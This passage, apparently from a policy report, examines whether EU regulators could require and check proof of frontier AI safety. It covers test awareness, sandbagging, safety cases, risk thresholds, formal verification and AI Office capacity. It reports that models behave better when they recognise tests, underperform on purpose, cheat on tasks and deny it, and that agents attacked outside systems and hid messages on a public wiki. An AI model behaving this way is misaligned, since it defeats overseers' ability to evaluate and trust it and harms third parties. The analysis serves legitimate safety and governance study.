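Someone may find that better method after release. Users attach new tools to models and can train open-weight models further, and better software for running agents can make an old model more capable. In October 2026 the institute reported on open-weight models for work on proteins, whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but its effect might not survive further training. A pass for the published version therefore might not apply to a modified copy.

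The Code of Practice requires a safety margin to allow for such gains. With an open-weight model, the margin has to cover nearly all of them, because the developer cannot withdraw the copies if the assessment later proves wrong.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Suppose it misbehaves at rate r in ordinary work but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises a fraction a of tests. The tester will then record r × (1 − a). If the model recognises 80% of tests and the tester records 1%, the true rate is 5%. If it recognises every test, the tester records zero whatever the true rate is.

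Awareness of being tested may explain some of the improvement in AISI's results. In just 2% of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified an alignment test. Anthropic's newer models, which attacked far less, identified the purpose much more often on both measures. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI says it cannot separate better alignment from greater awareness. AISI's caution seems right, because its experiment was not designed to distinguish between them.

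A model can also suspect that its surroundings are simulated without thinking that anyone is judging its conduct. In 24% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol stated that the results of its commands were fabricated. Astra did so far more often, and the other models did so in less than 10% of runs. This suspicion could bias a test in the opposite direction, since a model that thinks nobody can get hurt may behave worse than it would in real use.

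In a small experiment, peralice (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, measured the effect of awareness more directly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* describes how two Claude models were given a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was measuring their behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results "very tentative", and they come from one rather obvious trap. If they hold more widely, tests that Fable 5.2 always recognised would understate its cheating rate nearly fivefold.

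In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Another forum user, cheema (2026), objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives almost no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because a regulator would need those estimates to know how much to trust a passing result.

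Testers can try to make their tests look more like ordinary work, but capable agents are good at working out where they are. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it. Developers can also train models to behave the same way whether or not they think anyone is watching, a standard Anthropic includes in its published principles for Claude. But someone has to compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use to check whether that training worked.

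Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thought it was in a simulation, because models sometimes think so in real use too. OpenAI found signs of this in 0.76% of its internal traffic. A model's awareness that it may be in a test therefore weakens a pass as evidence of safety much more than it weakens a failure as evidence of danger.

### Deliberate underperformance

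A model might also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This can make low scores misleading, but not high ones. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the UK's hardest range in all 12 attempts, which it could not have done by underperforming. Sandbagging is most worrying when a developer defends a release by arguing that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

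There is less evidence of sandbagging than of evaluation awareness, but testers cannot rely on a model's own account of its work. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that AISI caught all five models it tested in July 2026 cheating on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Those models were trying to raise their scores, but a model that deliberately underperformed might be no more forthcoming.

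In a purpose-built exercise, the AI Security Institute has evaluated ten methods of detecting hidden abilities. Testers can train a model further on a task and see whether its score jumps, or compare its score with those of similar models. A model that writes excellent software but fails at simple hacking warrants further testing. These checks make it harder for a model to keep underperforming, but most need deeper access than outside evaluators usually get.

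### Volkswagen and training towards the test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test. The cars ran their full pollution controls during the test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software. The laboratory's measurements were accurate, but they showed little about what the cars emitted anywhere else. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

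Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat on emissions tests. An AI developer could unintentionally produce a similar result by training a model on tasks that resemble well-known tests until it behaves well whenever it recognises one. This would also be harder to prove, because nobody can yet read a model's parameters as reliably as investigators could read Volkswagen's code. But AI developers have been more open than Volkswagen was, since some of the best figures on evaluation awareness come from Anthropic and OpenAI.

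peralice's tests of Fable 5.2 fit this pattern. On a benchmark of traps for cheaters, the model cheated in about 10% of runs on average, against roughly 30% for Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flaw in its scoring, and it seemed to exploit weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5 did. Training may have taught it to avoid recognisable traps more than to avoid cheating, although a few days' work by one researcher cannot establish the cause.

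After the scandal, the EU began requiring emissions tests on real roads as well as in the laboratory. The nearest equivalent for AI is to monitor a model in actual use and compare its behaviour with the test results. Regulators could also keep some tests secret and replace them often. Developers would still be entitled to know the standard they had to meet, but they wouldn't need to see the questions, just as students don't before an exam.

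### What a pass can support

Passing a test can support a claim about one version of a model, with stated tools, safeguards and computing budget, in situations like those tested. AISI's results support the claim that, in simulated hacking challenges of this kind, Opus 5.5 with its cyber safeguards off would probably try to deliver malicious code to outsiders in fewer than 3% of scenarios. No test could have supported that claim for Mythos 5. AISI's results do not establish how Opus 5.5 would behave in a different kind of work, or when it did not suspect a test.

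The safety claim should also expire. A new version of the model, a much larger computing budget or an unexpected incident in real use would be a reason to test again. Even without these, a fixed expiry date would be sensible, because people keep finding better ways to use old models.

Passing a test is most convincing when the model is weak. If skilled testers try hard and cannot get a model through the easy steps of an attack, it is unlikely to manage the whole attack soon. If a model could carry out the attack, safety depends on whether it behaves well and whether its safeguards hold. AI Security Institute researchers call predicting whether a model will misbehave a "significantly harder scientific problem" than measuring what it can do. Tests therefore give the least assurance about these more capable models, which are the main concern of supporters of prior approval.

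A law could block a model's release after a serious test failure until the developer had fixed the problem and tested again. If the model passed, the law could permit release under the conditions tested and set a date for review. To justify broader release, the developer would need evidence from outside the tests, such as how the model's safeguards work or what it has done in real use.

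## What a proof of safety could consist of

A law that made release depend on proof of safety would have to define proof. Legislators could accept a safety case, which is a written argument supported by evidence. They could require the developer to show that the risk of disaster is below a set number, such as one in 10 million a year. Or they could demand a formal proof that a computer can check. Each standard is stricter than the one before, and no frontier model has clearly met any of them.

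### Safety cases

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Dangerous industries had traditionally relied on design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not push companies to examine the safety of a system as a whole. Safety cases make companies do this, and they have since spread to aviation, defence and self-driving cars. There is little hard evidence that they prevent accidents, though most practitioners think they work.

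*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough", the argument explains why the system meets that objective, and the evidence supports each step. The scope states which version, users and conditions the argument covers. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. A well-tested model can still be dangerous, so a report that the developer used the best available tests would not be a safety case.

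Earlier the same year, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, had described four kinds of argument that a developer could use:

- **Inability:** the model could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions.
- **Control:** the model might be able to, but safeguards prevent it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves well.
- **Deference:** AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the model safe.

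They expect developers to move down this list as models become more capable.

### A small safety case for biological weapons

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot materially help a novice make a biological weapon. It defines "materially" as doubling a novice's chance of success. The claim covers one version of the model, which runs on the developer's own servers, for the next six months. This is an inability argument, and following the steps that Clymer and colleagues set out, it might look like this:

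| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Some essential step stops almost all novices | Experts' account of the whole process, which outside biologists have checked | An easier route that the experts missed |
| The model does not get novices past that step | A trial with novices, with the safeguards off | Too few participants, or too little practice with the model |
| Testers brought out the most the model can do | Further training on the tasks, until scores stopped rising | A better method, or a model that underperforms on purpose |
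| The model will stay this weak for six months | A margin for better tools, and good security for the parameters | A new tool that adds more than the margin, or a theft |

The argument holds only if all four claims are true. If they are, the main claim follows, because a novice who cannot complete an essential step cannot make the weapon.

The 2025 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is the kind of evidence that the second claim needs. Its best estimate of the effect on a typical task, a factor of 1.4, is below the developer's limit of 2, but the top of its plausible range, 2.62, is above it. Raman and colleagues suggest that a developer might compare either figure with its limit, and that a range overlapping the limit should prompt a larger study. This safety case would therefore have had a gap even for the models of mid-2025. Uncertainty shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the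 square root of the number of participants, so if the best estimate stayed at 1.4, the trial would have needed about 470 people instead of 153 to bring the top of the range down to 2.

If the developer's next model can guide a novice through the difficult step, the second claim is false, and the developer has to switch to a control argument. The main claim is now that novices cannot get this help from the model as the developer offers it, and the evidence is about refusals, filters and checks on customers.

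Suppose the model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and a separate filter catches 99%. If the two fail independently, one request in 1,000 gets through. But a disguise that gets a request past the model may also get it past the filter. In the worst case, the model answers every request the filter misses, and one in 100 gets through. The safety case therefore has to include evidence of how often both safeguards fail on the same request, which separate tests cannot provide.

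A developer can't use the control argument for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards. The trustworthiness argument doesn't help much either, since people can retrain the model to behave differently. For these models, inability is the only one of the first three arguments that works against a determined attacker. A developer that can no longer make the inability argument has no good safety case for publishing the model's parameters.

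Trustworthiness arguments matter more when the danger comes from the model's own conduct, as in the break-ins of summer 2026. Clymer and colleagues think developers will probably need fundamental research advances to make these arguments for advanced models. Test evidence has weaknesses, and a model may also behave well only until it gets a good opportunity to misbehave. Deference to AI advisers doesn't avoid these problems, because someone first has to show that the advisers are trustworthy.

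### Objections to safety cases

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, support safety cases but think AI researchers have adopted the name without enough of the method. They mainly object that safety cases for frontier AI start too late. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as the one for bird strikes are only part of the argument. Frontier AI researchers tend to argue instead that a finished model is safe because testers could not make it do anything terrible.

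The kind of safety case they want would begin before training. In the biological example, the developer would have to explain which dangerous material it removed from the training data, what it left in and why. The Code of Practice's Model Report, a partial safety case, comes much later, around the day of release.

They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company has already decided. They take the warning from the official review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. A legal duty to submit a safety case could easily lead to paper safety, because the developer would be writing to get permission.

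The criticism about timing is convincing, especially after a summer in which models did damage before their release. But the York researchers' method doesn't answer the hardest question, which is whether the risk that remains after safety training is small enough. In their own example, on biological and similar weapons, a developer cannot remove all the dangerous knowledge from its training data, so it trains the model to refuse, then adds a further method of safety training. Someone then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and the researchers' method would leave a good record of that decision. They acknowledge that AI lacks the established standards from which other industries derive safety requirements.

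Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, who summarised the independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence about risk instead. The concern is plausible, because a researcher whose job is to argue that a model is safe will look for reasons to think so, and may stop looking once the argument seems complete. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development.

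One remedy is to have somebody argue the other side. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators review each safety case alongside a "risk case", an argument that the model is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues point out that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, which their inventors meant as a replacement for safety cases. That history is a reason for caution about the format, but a well-informed opponent is still needed because the developer has a strong incentive to leave out the best objections.

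### A trial of a published safety case

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) describes a team's attempt to use a real safety case. Four people with varied backgrounds spent 12 weeks working through a decision at RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots share a workspace with people. RobotCorp wanted an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write its software. The team focused on the danger of scheming, in which the agent secretly works against the people it serves.

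Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that the model lacked the stealth and situational awareness it would need to cause severe harm through scheming. RobotCorp hoped to reuse that argument but found three obstacles. DeepMind's claim covered only use inside Google, under oversight that RobotCorp did not have. Reviewers took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion in damage, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. The team also judged the case unsound because DeepMind's researchers and later reviewers had raised objections that remained unresolved. For example, the comparison between the model and humans reversed on two of five tasks.

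The person who led the earlier review also co-wrote the paper, so the trial is not an independent second opinion. But the first two obstacles do not depend on anyone's judgment of the evidence. Any European company that builds on a frontier model would face them, because it buys the model without the oversight that was in place in the laboratory where the developer tested it.

RobotCorp changed its decision. Instead of approving the agent, it would pay for better controls and more evidence, and decide later. The team also found gaps in its draft. It had set a target of 1 in 10,000 without deriving that figure. When it compared the agent with a disloyal employee, it noticed dangers it had overlooked, such as the agent influencing staff or helping an outsider get the company's data.

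The paper's larger concern is whether the people who approve a model understand it. A good safety case used to be fairly strong evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. Now an AI model can write a coherent one that nobody at the company has thought through. Barrett and colleagues therefore call a good safety case "necessary but not sufficient" as evidence of understanding. They devised tests for the executive who signs it, such as defending the argument without AI help, predicting what would change if one piece of evidence were weaker, and finding the flaw in a plausible machine-written argument. They never ran these tests, so nobody knows yet whether an executive could pass them or whether passing would lead to better decisions.

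No frontier model seems to have met this standard. In 2024 AISI considered it impossible to build full safety cases for models much more advanced than those of the time, particularly for loss of control. DeepMind's argument for Gemini 2.5 is a serious attempt at part of a safety case, but it covered only one danger and did not hold up under review. Barrett and colleagues expect that inability arguments will soon stop working for the most capable models. These arguments have already stopped working for cyberattacks, since OpenAI itself rates GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability as Critical. A developer could probably still make a good safety case for a weaker model, but the dispute over EU law is mainly about the strongest ones.

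### A numerical limit on risk

A safety case needs a definition of "safe enough", and a regulator could set it as a number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites US aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, along with limits from the nuclear industry. For a nuclear plant, the UK's regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

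Buhl and colleagues' sketch of an AI safety case includes an illustrative limit on risk. The chance that a model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths would have to stay below 1 in 10 million a year.

Nobody could confirm such a figure by watching models in use, because by the rule of three that would take about 30 million years of operation without a disaster. Aviation has the same difficulty, since confirming its limit directly would take 3 billion flight hours, so engineers calculate the risk from the parts instead. For example, an aircraft might be able to land safely with any one of three hydraulic systems, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three in that hour is 1 in a billion. The engineers can measure each system's failure rate, and they know enough about the aircraft to look for a single event,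 such as an explosion, that would disable all three. Nuclear engineers do something similar with diagrams that trace an accident back to its possible causes and forward to its possible results.

AI researchers have begun to build such models. In one approach, which Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, researchers divide an attack into steps, estimate how often it would succeed without AI, use test scores to estimate how much a model changes each step, and combine the results. They have applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. A calculation for biological weapons might use these invented figures:

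- Ten groups a year seriously try to make a biological weapon.
- One in ten of those groups relies on this model.
- One in ten of those gets past the safeguards.
- For one in 100 of those, the model's help turns failure into success.
- One in ten of the resulting attacks kills at least 1,000 people.

Multiplying these gives 1 in 10,000 a year, which is 1,000 times the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. But each figure is a guess. If each could plausibly be ten times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the result could be wrong by a factor of about 170 (10^√5) in either direction. The true risk could then plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 1.7 million to 1 in 60. That range spans a factor of about 30,000, while the UK's limits for unacceptable and broadly acceptable nuclear risk are only 100 times apart, so a regulator could not tell from this estimate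 whether the model's risk was acceptable.

Better estimates would require information that no single organisation has. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence about how many attackers there are and what they want. There have also been few incidents to learn from, and researchers don't understand well why models fail. Loss of control is even harder to estimate because, according to Ziosi and colleagues, there are no relevant historical data. The break-ins of summer 2026 have since provided a little, but a handful of incidents with limited damage are almost no help in estimating how often catastrophes would occur.

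A strict limit would also give a developer a reason to produce a low estimate, and it could do so without an obvious lie because it would be choosing five uncertain figures. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to estimate separate steps, so that nobody can manipulate the total. But if a regulator sets the limit in advance, a company can't see the estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable.

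For now, they recommend using numerical limits indirectly. A company or regulator would decide how much risk is too much, estimate which abilities would bring a model to that level, and base most decisions on tests of those abilities. This makes sense because testers can measure an ability far more reliably than anyone can estimate the chance of a massacre. It also makes disagreements about acceptable risk explicit. Companies already set ability thresholds, but they seldom state the view of acceptable risk that each threshold implies.

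No frontier model has been shown to meet a numerical risk limit. EU law doesn't set one, and the companies' published policies do not combine a probability with a severity. A developer that published a figure below 1 in 10 million could not show that the figure was right.

This may change as the science matures. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Once engineers had a deeper theory of how structures behave, the failure rate fell below 0.4% a decade. But bridge builders had many collapses to learn from, and most did only local damage.

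### Formal proof and guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, think that tests alone will never provide enough assurance for the most dangerous systems. They describe a family of methods, which they call "guaranteed safe AI", with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct, or proves an upper limit on the chance that the system does not meet it.

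A warehouse robot makes a simple example. Suppose that an AI system nobody understands steers the robot. The specification is that the robot must never be moving when it touches a person. In the world model, the robot travels at speed v, takes time t to react and then slows at rate a. A person may walk in any direction at any speed up to u, and the sensors always detect people. The robot stops in time if it starts braking when the person is at least this far away:

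distance = vt + v²/(2a) + u(t + v/a)

The first two terms are how far the robot travels before it stops, and the last is how far the person can walk in that time. With v = 2 metres per second, t = 0.1 seconds, a = 4 metres per second squared and u = 2 metres per second, the distance is 1.9 metres. A small program that overrides the AI and brakes whenever somebody comes within 1.9 metres therefore guarantees that the robot meets the specification. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI works or what its goals are. It also doesn't require predicting where people will walk, because it allows for movement in any direction up to the maximum speed.

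But the guarantee depends on the world model being accurate. On a wet floor that halves the braking, the robot needs 3.4 metres to stop, so it can hit someone even though the proof is still mathematically valid.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept this and would include the uncertainty in the guarantee. If the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million, that minimum is 99.9% over 1,000 steps but only 37% over a million, and a model in wide use takes far more than a million steps.

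Tegmark and Omohundro, who both co-wrote the 2024 paper, had made a more sweeping proposal in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They wanted powerful software to carry a proof that it met its specification, and hardware to run only software that had one. Laboratory machines that make DNA, drones and the factories that make AI chips would also need a proof of safety before they started. The appeal is that people could use a proof from an AI they did not trust, because even a very intelligent system cannot prove a false theorem and checking a proof takes little computation.

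They did not expect neural networks, the technology behind today's large models, to pass such checks, because their inner workings are too messy. Neural networks would instead discover useful methods, which AI would rewrite as ordinary software with a proof attached. This is consistent with Russell's preference for systems that are safe by design. If EU law required this kind of proof, developers would have to replace their current products with a different technology that does not yet exist at the same level of ability.

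### Harm, the world and large networks

Writing the specification is difficult even for apparently simple goals. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exploited unknown software flaws, which a proof of this kind could have ruled out. But they also used real credentials that people had left exposed online, and even a perfectly verified login system would have accepted those.

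For a chatbot, the specification might be that it never gives harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that this is hard to formalise because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it and what they do next, and because people disagree about what counts as harm. A developer could instead require the model never to give advice that it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to determine what the model believes. The claim about biological weapons has the same problem as harmful advice, since the same laboratory instructions may help either a vaccine researcher or a terrorist.

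Narrower specifications are much more practical. A rule that a DNA synthesis machine must not make any sequence on a given list is precise, and engineers could verify the software that enforces it. The rule would not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

Some critics doubt that anyone could model the world well enough. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought that a proof might stop being relevant when physicists revised their theories, and that a provably safe design might need an impossible amount of computing. Dalrymple and colleagues answer the first point well by noting that present physics is extremely accurate in the conditions where AI operates. Modelling people is harder, and they concede that an accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an AI with general human-level abilities. The warehouse robot avoids this problem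 by allowing for anything a person might do. A chatbot cannot do the same, because some user could find a harmful use for almost any useful answer.

They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans against humanity would have to predict the world well, so good world models must be possible. This may be true, but a model inside an AI is of little use to a verifier unless people can extract and check it. Their better reply is that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so others can challenge them.

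Verifying the network itself is a separate problem. In a simple type of network, each internal unit is either on or off for a given input, so 300 units have 2^300 possible patterns, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Verification software can rule out large groups of patterns at once, but the work still grows quickly with size. Researchers have mostly verified small controllers and image classifiers, typically with thousands to millions of parameters. A typical result is that no tiny change to a particular picture will alter the label the network gives it. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and the properties regulators care about are far more complicated. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with general-purpose networks, given long-standing doubts that these methods are practical even for much more modest software.

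### What AI's mathematical proofs change

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro noted that it is hard to write software that meets a specification and hard to prove that it does. People had done both for seL4, the small core of an operating system, but only with enormous effort. Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that AI would soon do this work quickly and at scale.

They pointed to rapid progress in finding proofs. In 2020 an OpenAI model proved 56.5% of the theorems in MetaMath, a collection of computer-checked mathematics, and two years later a system from Meta proved 82.6%. AI's successes with computer-checked mathematics in 2026 are further evidence of this progress. People can trust such a proof without following its reasoning, because a computer checks every step. If AI can find proofs about software as well, formal verification should take much less work, and developers will find it harder to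 dismiss as practical only for small programs.

People still have to choose what to prove. There is no agreed statement of what it means for a general-purpose model to be safe, whereas a well-known mathematical conjecture has a precise statement that mathematicians already accept. A safety theorem would also have to include the world model, which might run to millions of lines, and a mistake there could make a correct proof worthless. AI could write the specification and the world model too, but somebody would have to understand them well enough to notice what was missing. Barrett and colleagues found the same difficulty with machine-written safety cases.

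No frontier model has, or is close to having, a formal proof that it will not cause serious harm. But developers could already use proofs for some of the software around a model. The agents at OpenAI first reached the internet through an internal server that supplied software packages. A regulator could reasonably ask for a proof that such a server never forwards a request to an outside address, because that is a precise claim about ordinary code. The proof would rule out that route completely, which no number of passed tests can do, but it would not cover the other routes out of the sandbox or show that the model was safe.

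## Whether regulators can check developers' claims

Someone outside the company would have to check any proof of safety the law required, and critics of prior approval doubt that the EU could. They say the AI Office has too few experts and too little access to the models, depends on evidence that developers select, and has no agreed standard for judging that evidence. More funding could fix the shortage of experts, and the Commission already has the legal power to demand access. But even a large, well-equipped regulator would have trouble with evidence selected by developers and the lack of an agreed standard.

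### How many people the AI Office has

Just before enforcement began in August 2026, the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people, according to The Next Web. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who gave figures of 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, out of 145 in the whole office. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the safety team, it would have 76 people, short of the 100 that the drafters of the Code's safety chapter supported. The think tank Pour Demain recommends that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026).

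Whether 38 people are too few depends on what the law requires them to do. Epoch AI counted about two new models a month crossing the threshold in 2024. If approving each one took five people three months, 24 approvals a year would need 30 full-time staff, leaving eight for everything else. If reviewers also ran their own tests, and each approval took ten people instead of five, the office would need 60. But if the law required approval only for the most capable new models, perhaps eight a year, five-person reviews would need only ten staff. Although these inputs are guesses, they suggest that the present unit could examine a handful of safety cases a year but not license every model above the threshold.

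Chloé Touzet of SaferAI similarly told Soares that the office should concentrate its enforcement on the few developers with the most capable models. In May, five members of the European Parliament from several political groups wrote to the Commission that the office's resources did not seem to match the "scale and complexity" of its existing tasks, The Next Web reports.

More posts will not necessarily bring more expertise, because the office recruits from the same small group of specialists as the companies, which can pay them far more. Christoph thinks independent evaluators are even scarcer. The Commission has tried to compensate by appointing a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts in June for two-year terms, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). It can ask panel members to carry out evaluations, which should help with specialised subjects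 such as virology, because the office could hardly employ an expert on every question.

The office could also use AI models to search test records for problems, as the developers do. That would let a small team check far more records, but the best models for this work come from the companies the office supervises.

### Access to Mythos

The AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled in the months before August to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web. The Commission promised a plan for more orderly access. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September after negotiations with Anthropic, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). It already had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had promised the access three months earlier,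 and the agency still had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1, Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported.

This record is poor, but it is weak evidence of how the Commission's powers would perform, because the access was obtained by request and ENISA doesn't enforce the AI Act. Since August the Commission has been able to demand access and fine developers that refuse. A rule requiring prior approval would put more pressure on developers, because they could not sell a model in Europe until the office had seen what it needed.

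The UK's AI Security Institute has plenty of expertise but no legal power to demand a model, so it relies on developers to let it test theirs voluntarily. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, nearly three times as many people as the EU's AI safety team had in 2026, and funding of about £66 million a year. Its tests of frontier models are among the best available.

Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 shows how much that matters. Anthropic did not let the institute test the model beforehand, although it gave access to similar American organisations. Citing the *Financial Times*, Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its testing before release. The institute published test results on the model in October, too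 late to affect the release.

An authority with the UK's staff and the EU's powers would be much better placed to check developers' claims than either is now. But running its own tests would also bring dangers. In July 2026, a test run by the British institute allowed Mythos 5 to attack a real software project, despite the institute's experience.

### From the first requests to the planned investigations

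Reports differ on when the Commission first used its new powers, mostly because they describe different batches of requests. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the first batch went out on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. As a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, Mätzler is a good source for the date. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* supports it. On 26 August it quoted Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, as saying that the Commission had used the powers for the first time that week.

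Virkkunen said that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave external evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored models after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) linked the summer's incidents to requests sent to dozens of companies, but most of those companies may have received only the copyright questions.

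The Commission did not reveal whether OpenAI or Anthropic received requests in August. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that the requests went mainly to companies not already in informal talks with the AI Office, and that the office was talking to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used DseWiki, a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about this use, but the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks. On 11 September researchers published details of a May attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a public registry of software packages.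 That day Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control, and that the Commission could order a recall in extreme cases.

By 9 October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the attacks, according to the German news report *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered them insufficient. Some later accounts date these requests to October and describe them as the start of an investigation.

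Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked both companies further questions in November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. In the newest account, dated 6 December, Stanciuc quotes a spokesperson confirming only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the Act's disputed exemption for research.

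Five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission had asked three rounds of questions and had not opened a formal case. That pace is roughly in line with its record. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, whose duties on the largest platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening the case.

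US political pressure may slow it further. Soares reports that when the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation.

Supporters of prior approval can point to this slowness. Under the current rules, a developer can keep selling its models while the Commission waits for answers. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, between the October requests and the report of planned investigations. If the company had needed approval, it would have had a strong reason to answer fully the first time. But the AI Office would then have faced the pressure that critics of prior approval warn about, with customers waiting and the model already on sale in the United States.

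### Evidence that the developer selects

Even with enough staff and full access, a regulator would mostly read what the developer sent and do little of the testing itself. Uuk describes an open letter in which several research and advocacy groups complain to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including claims about training compute and test results.

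The Code of Practice gives the AI Office some raw results to check, but its minimum of five random samples per evaluation is too small to find rare failures reliably. If a model did something alarming in 2% of runs, five samples would have only about a 10% chance (1 − 0.98^5) of including an example.

The office could go further and repeat some of the tests. Suppose it reruns 20 tests chosen at random from a long report. If the developer has misreported one result in ten, the office has an 88% chance of finding at least one. If the developer has misreported only one in 100, the chance falls to 18%. Spot checks are therefore likely to expose widespread fabrication, which is probably rare, but can easily miss a single crucial error. They also can't reveal a test that the developer ran but left out of the report.

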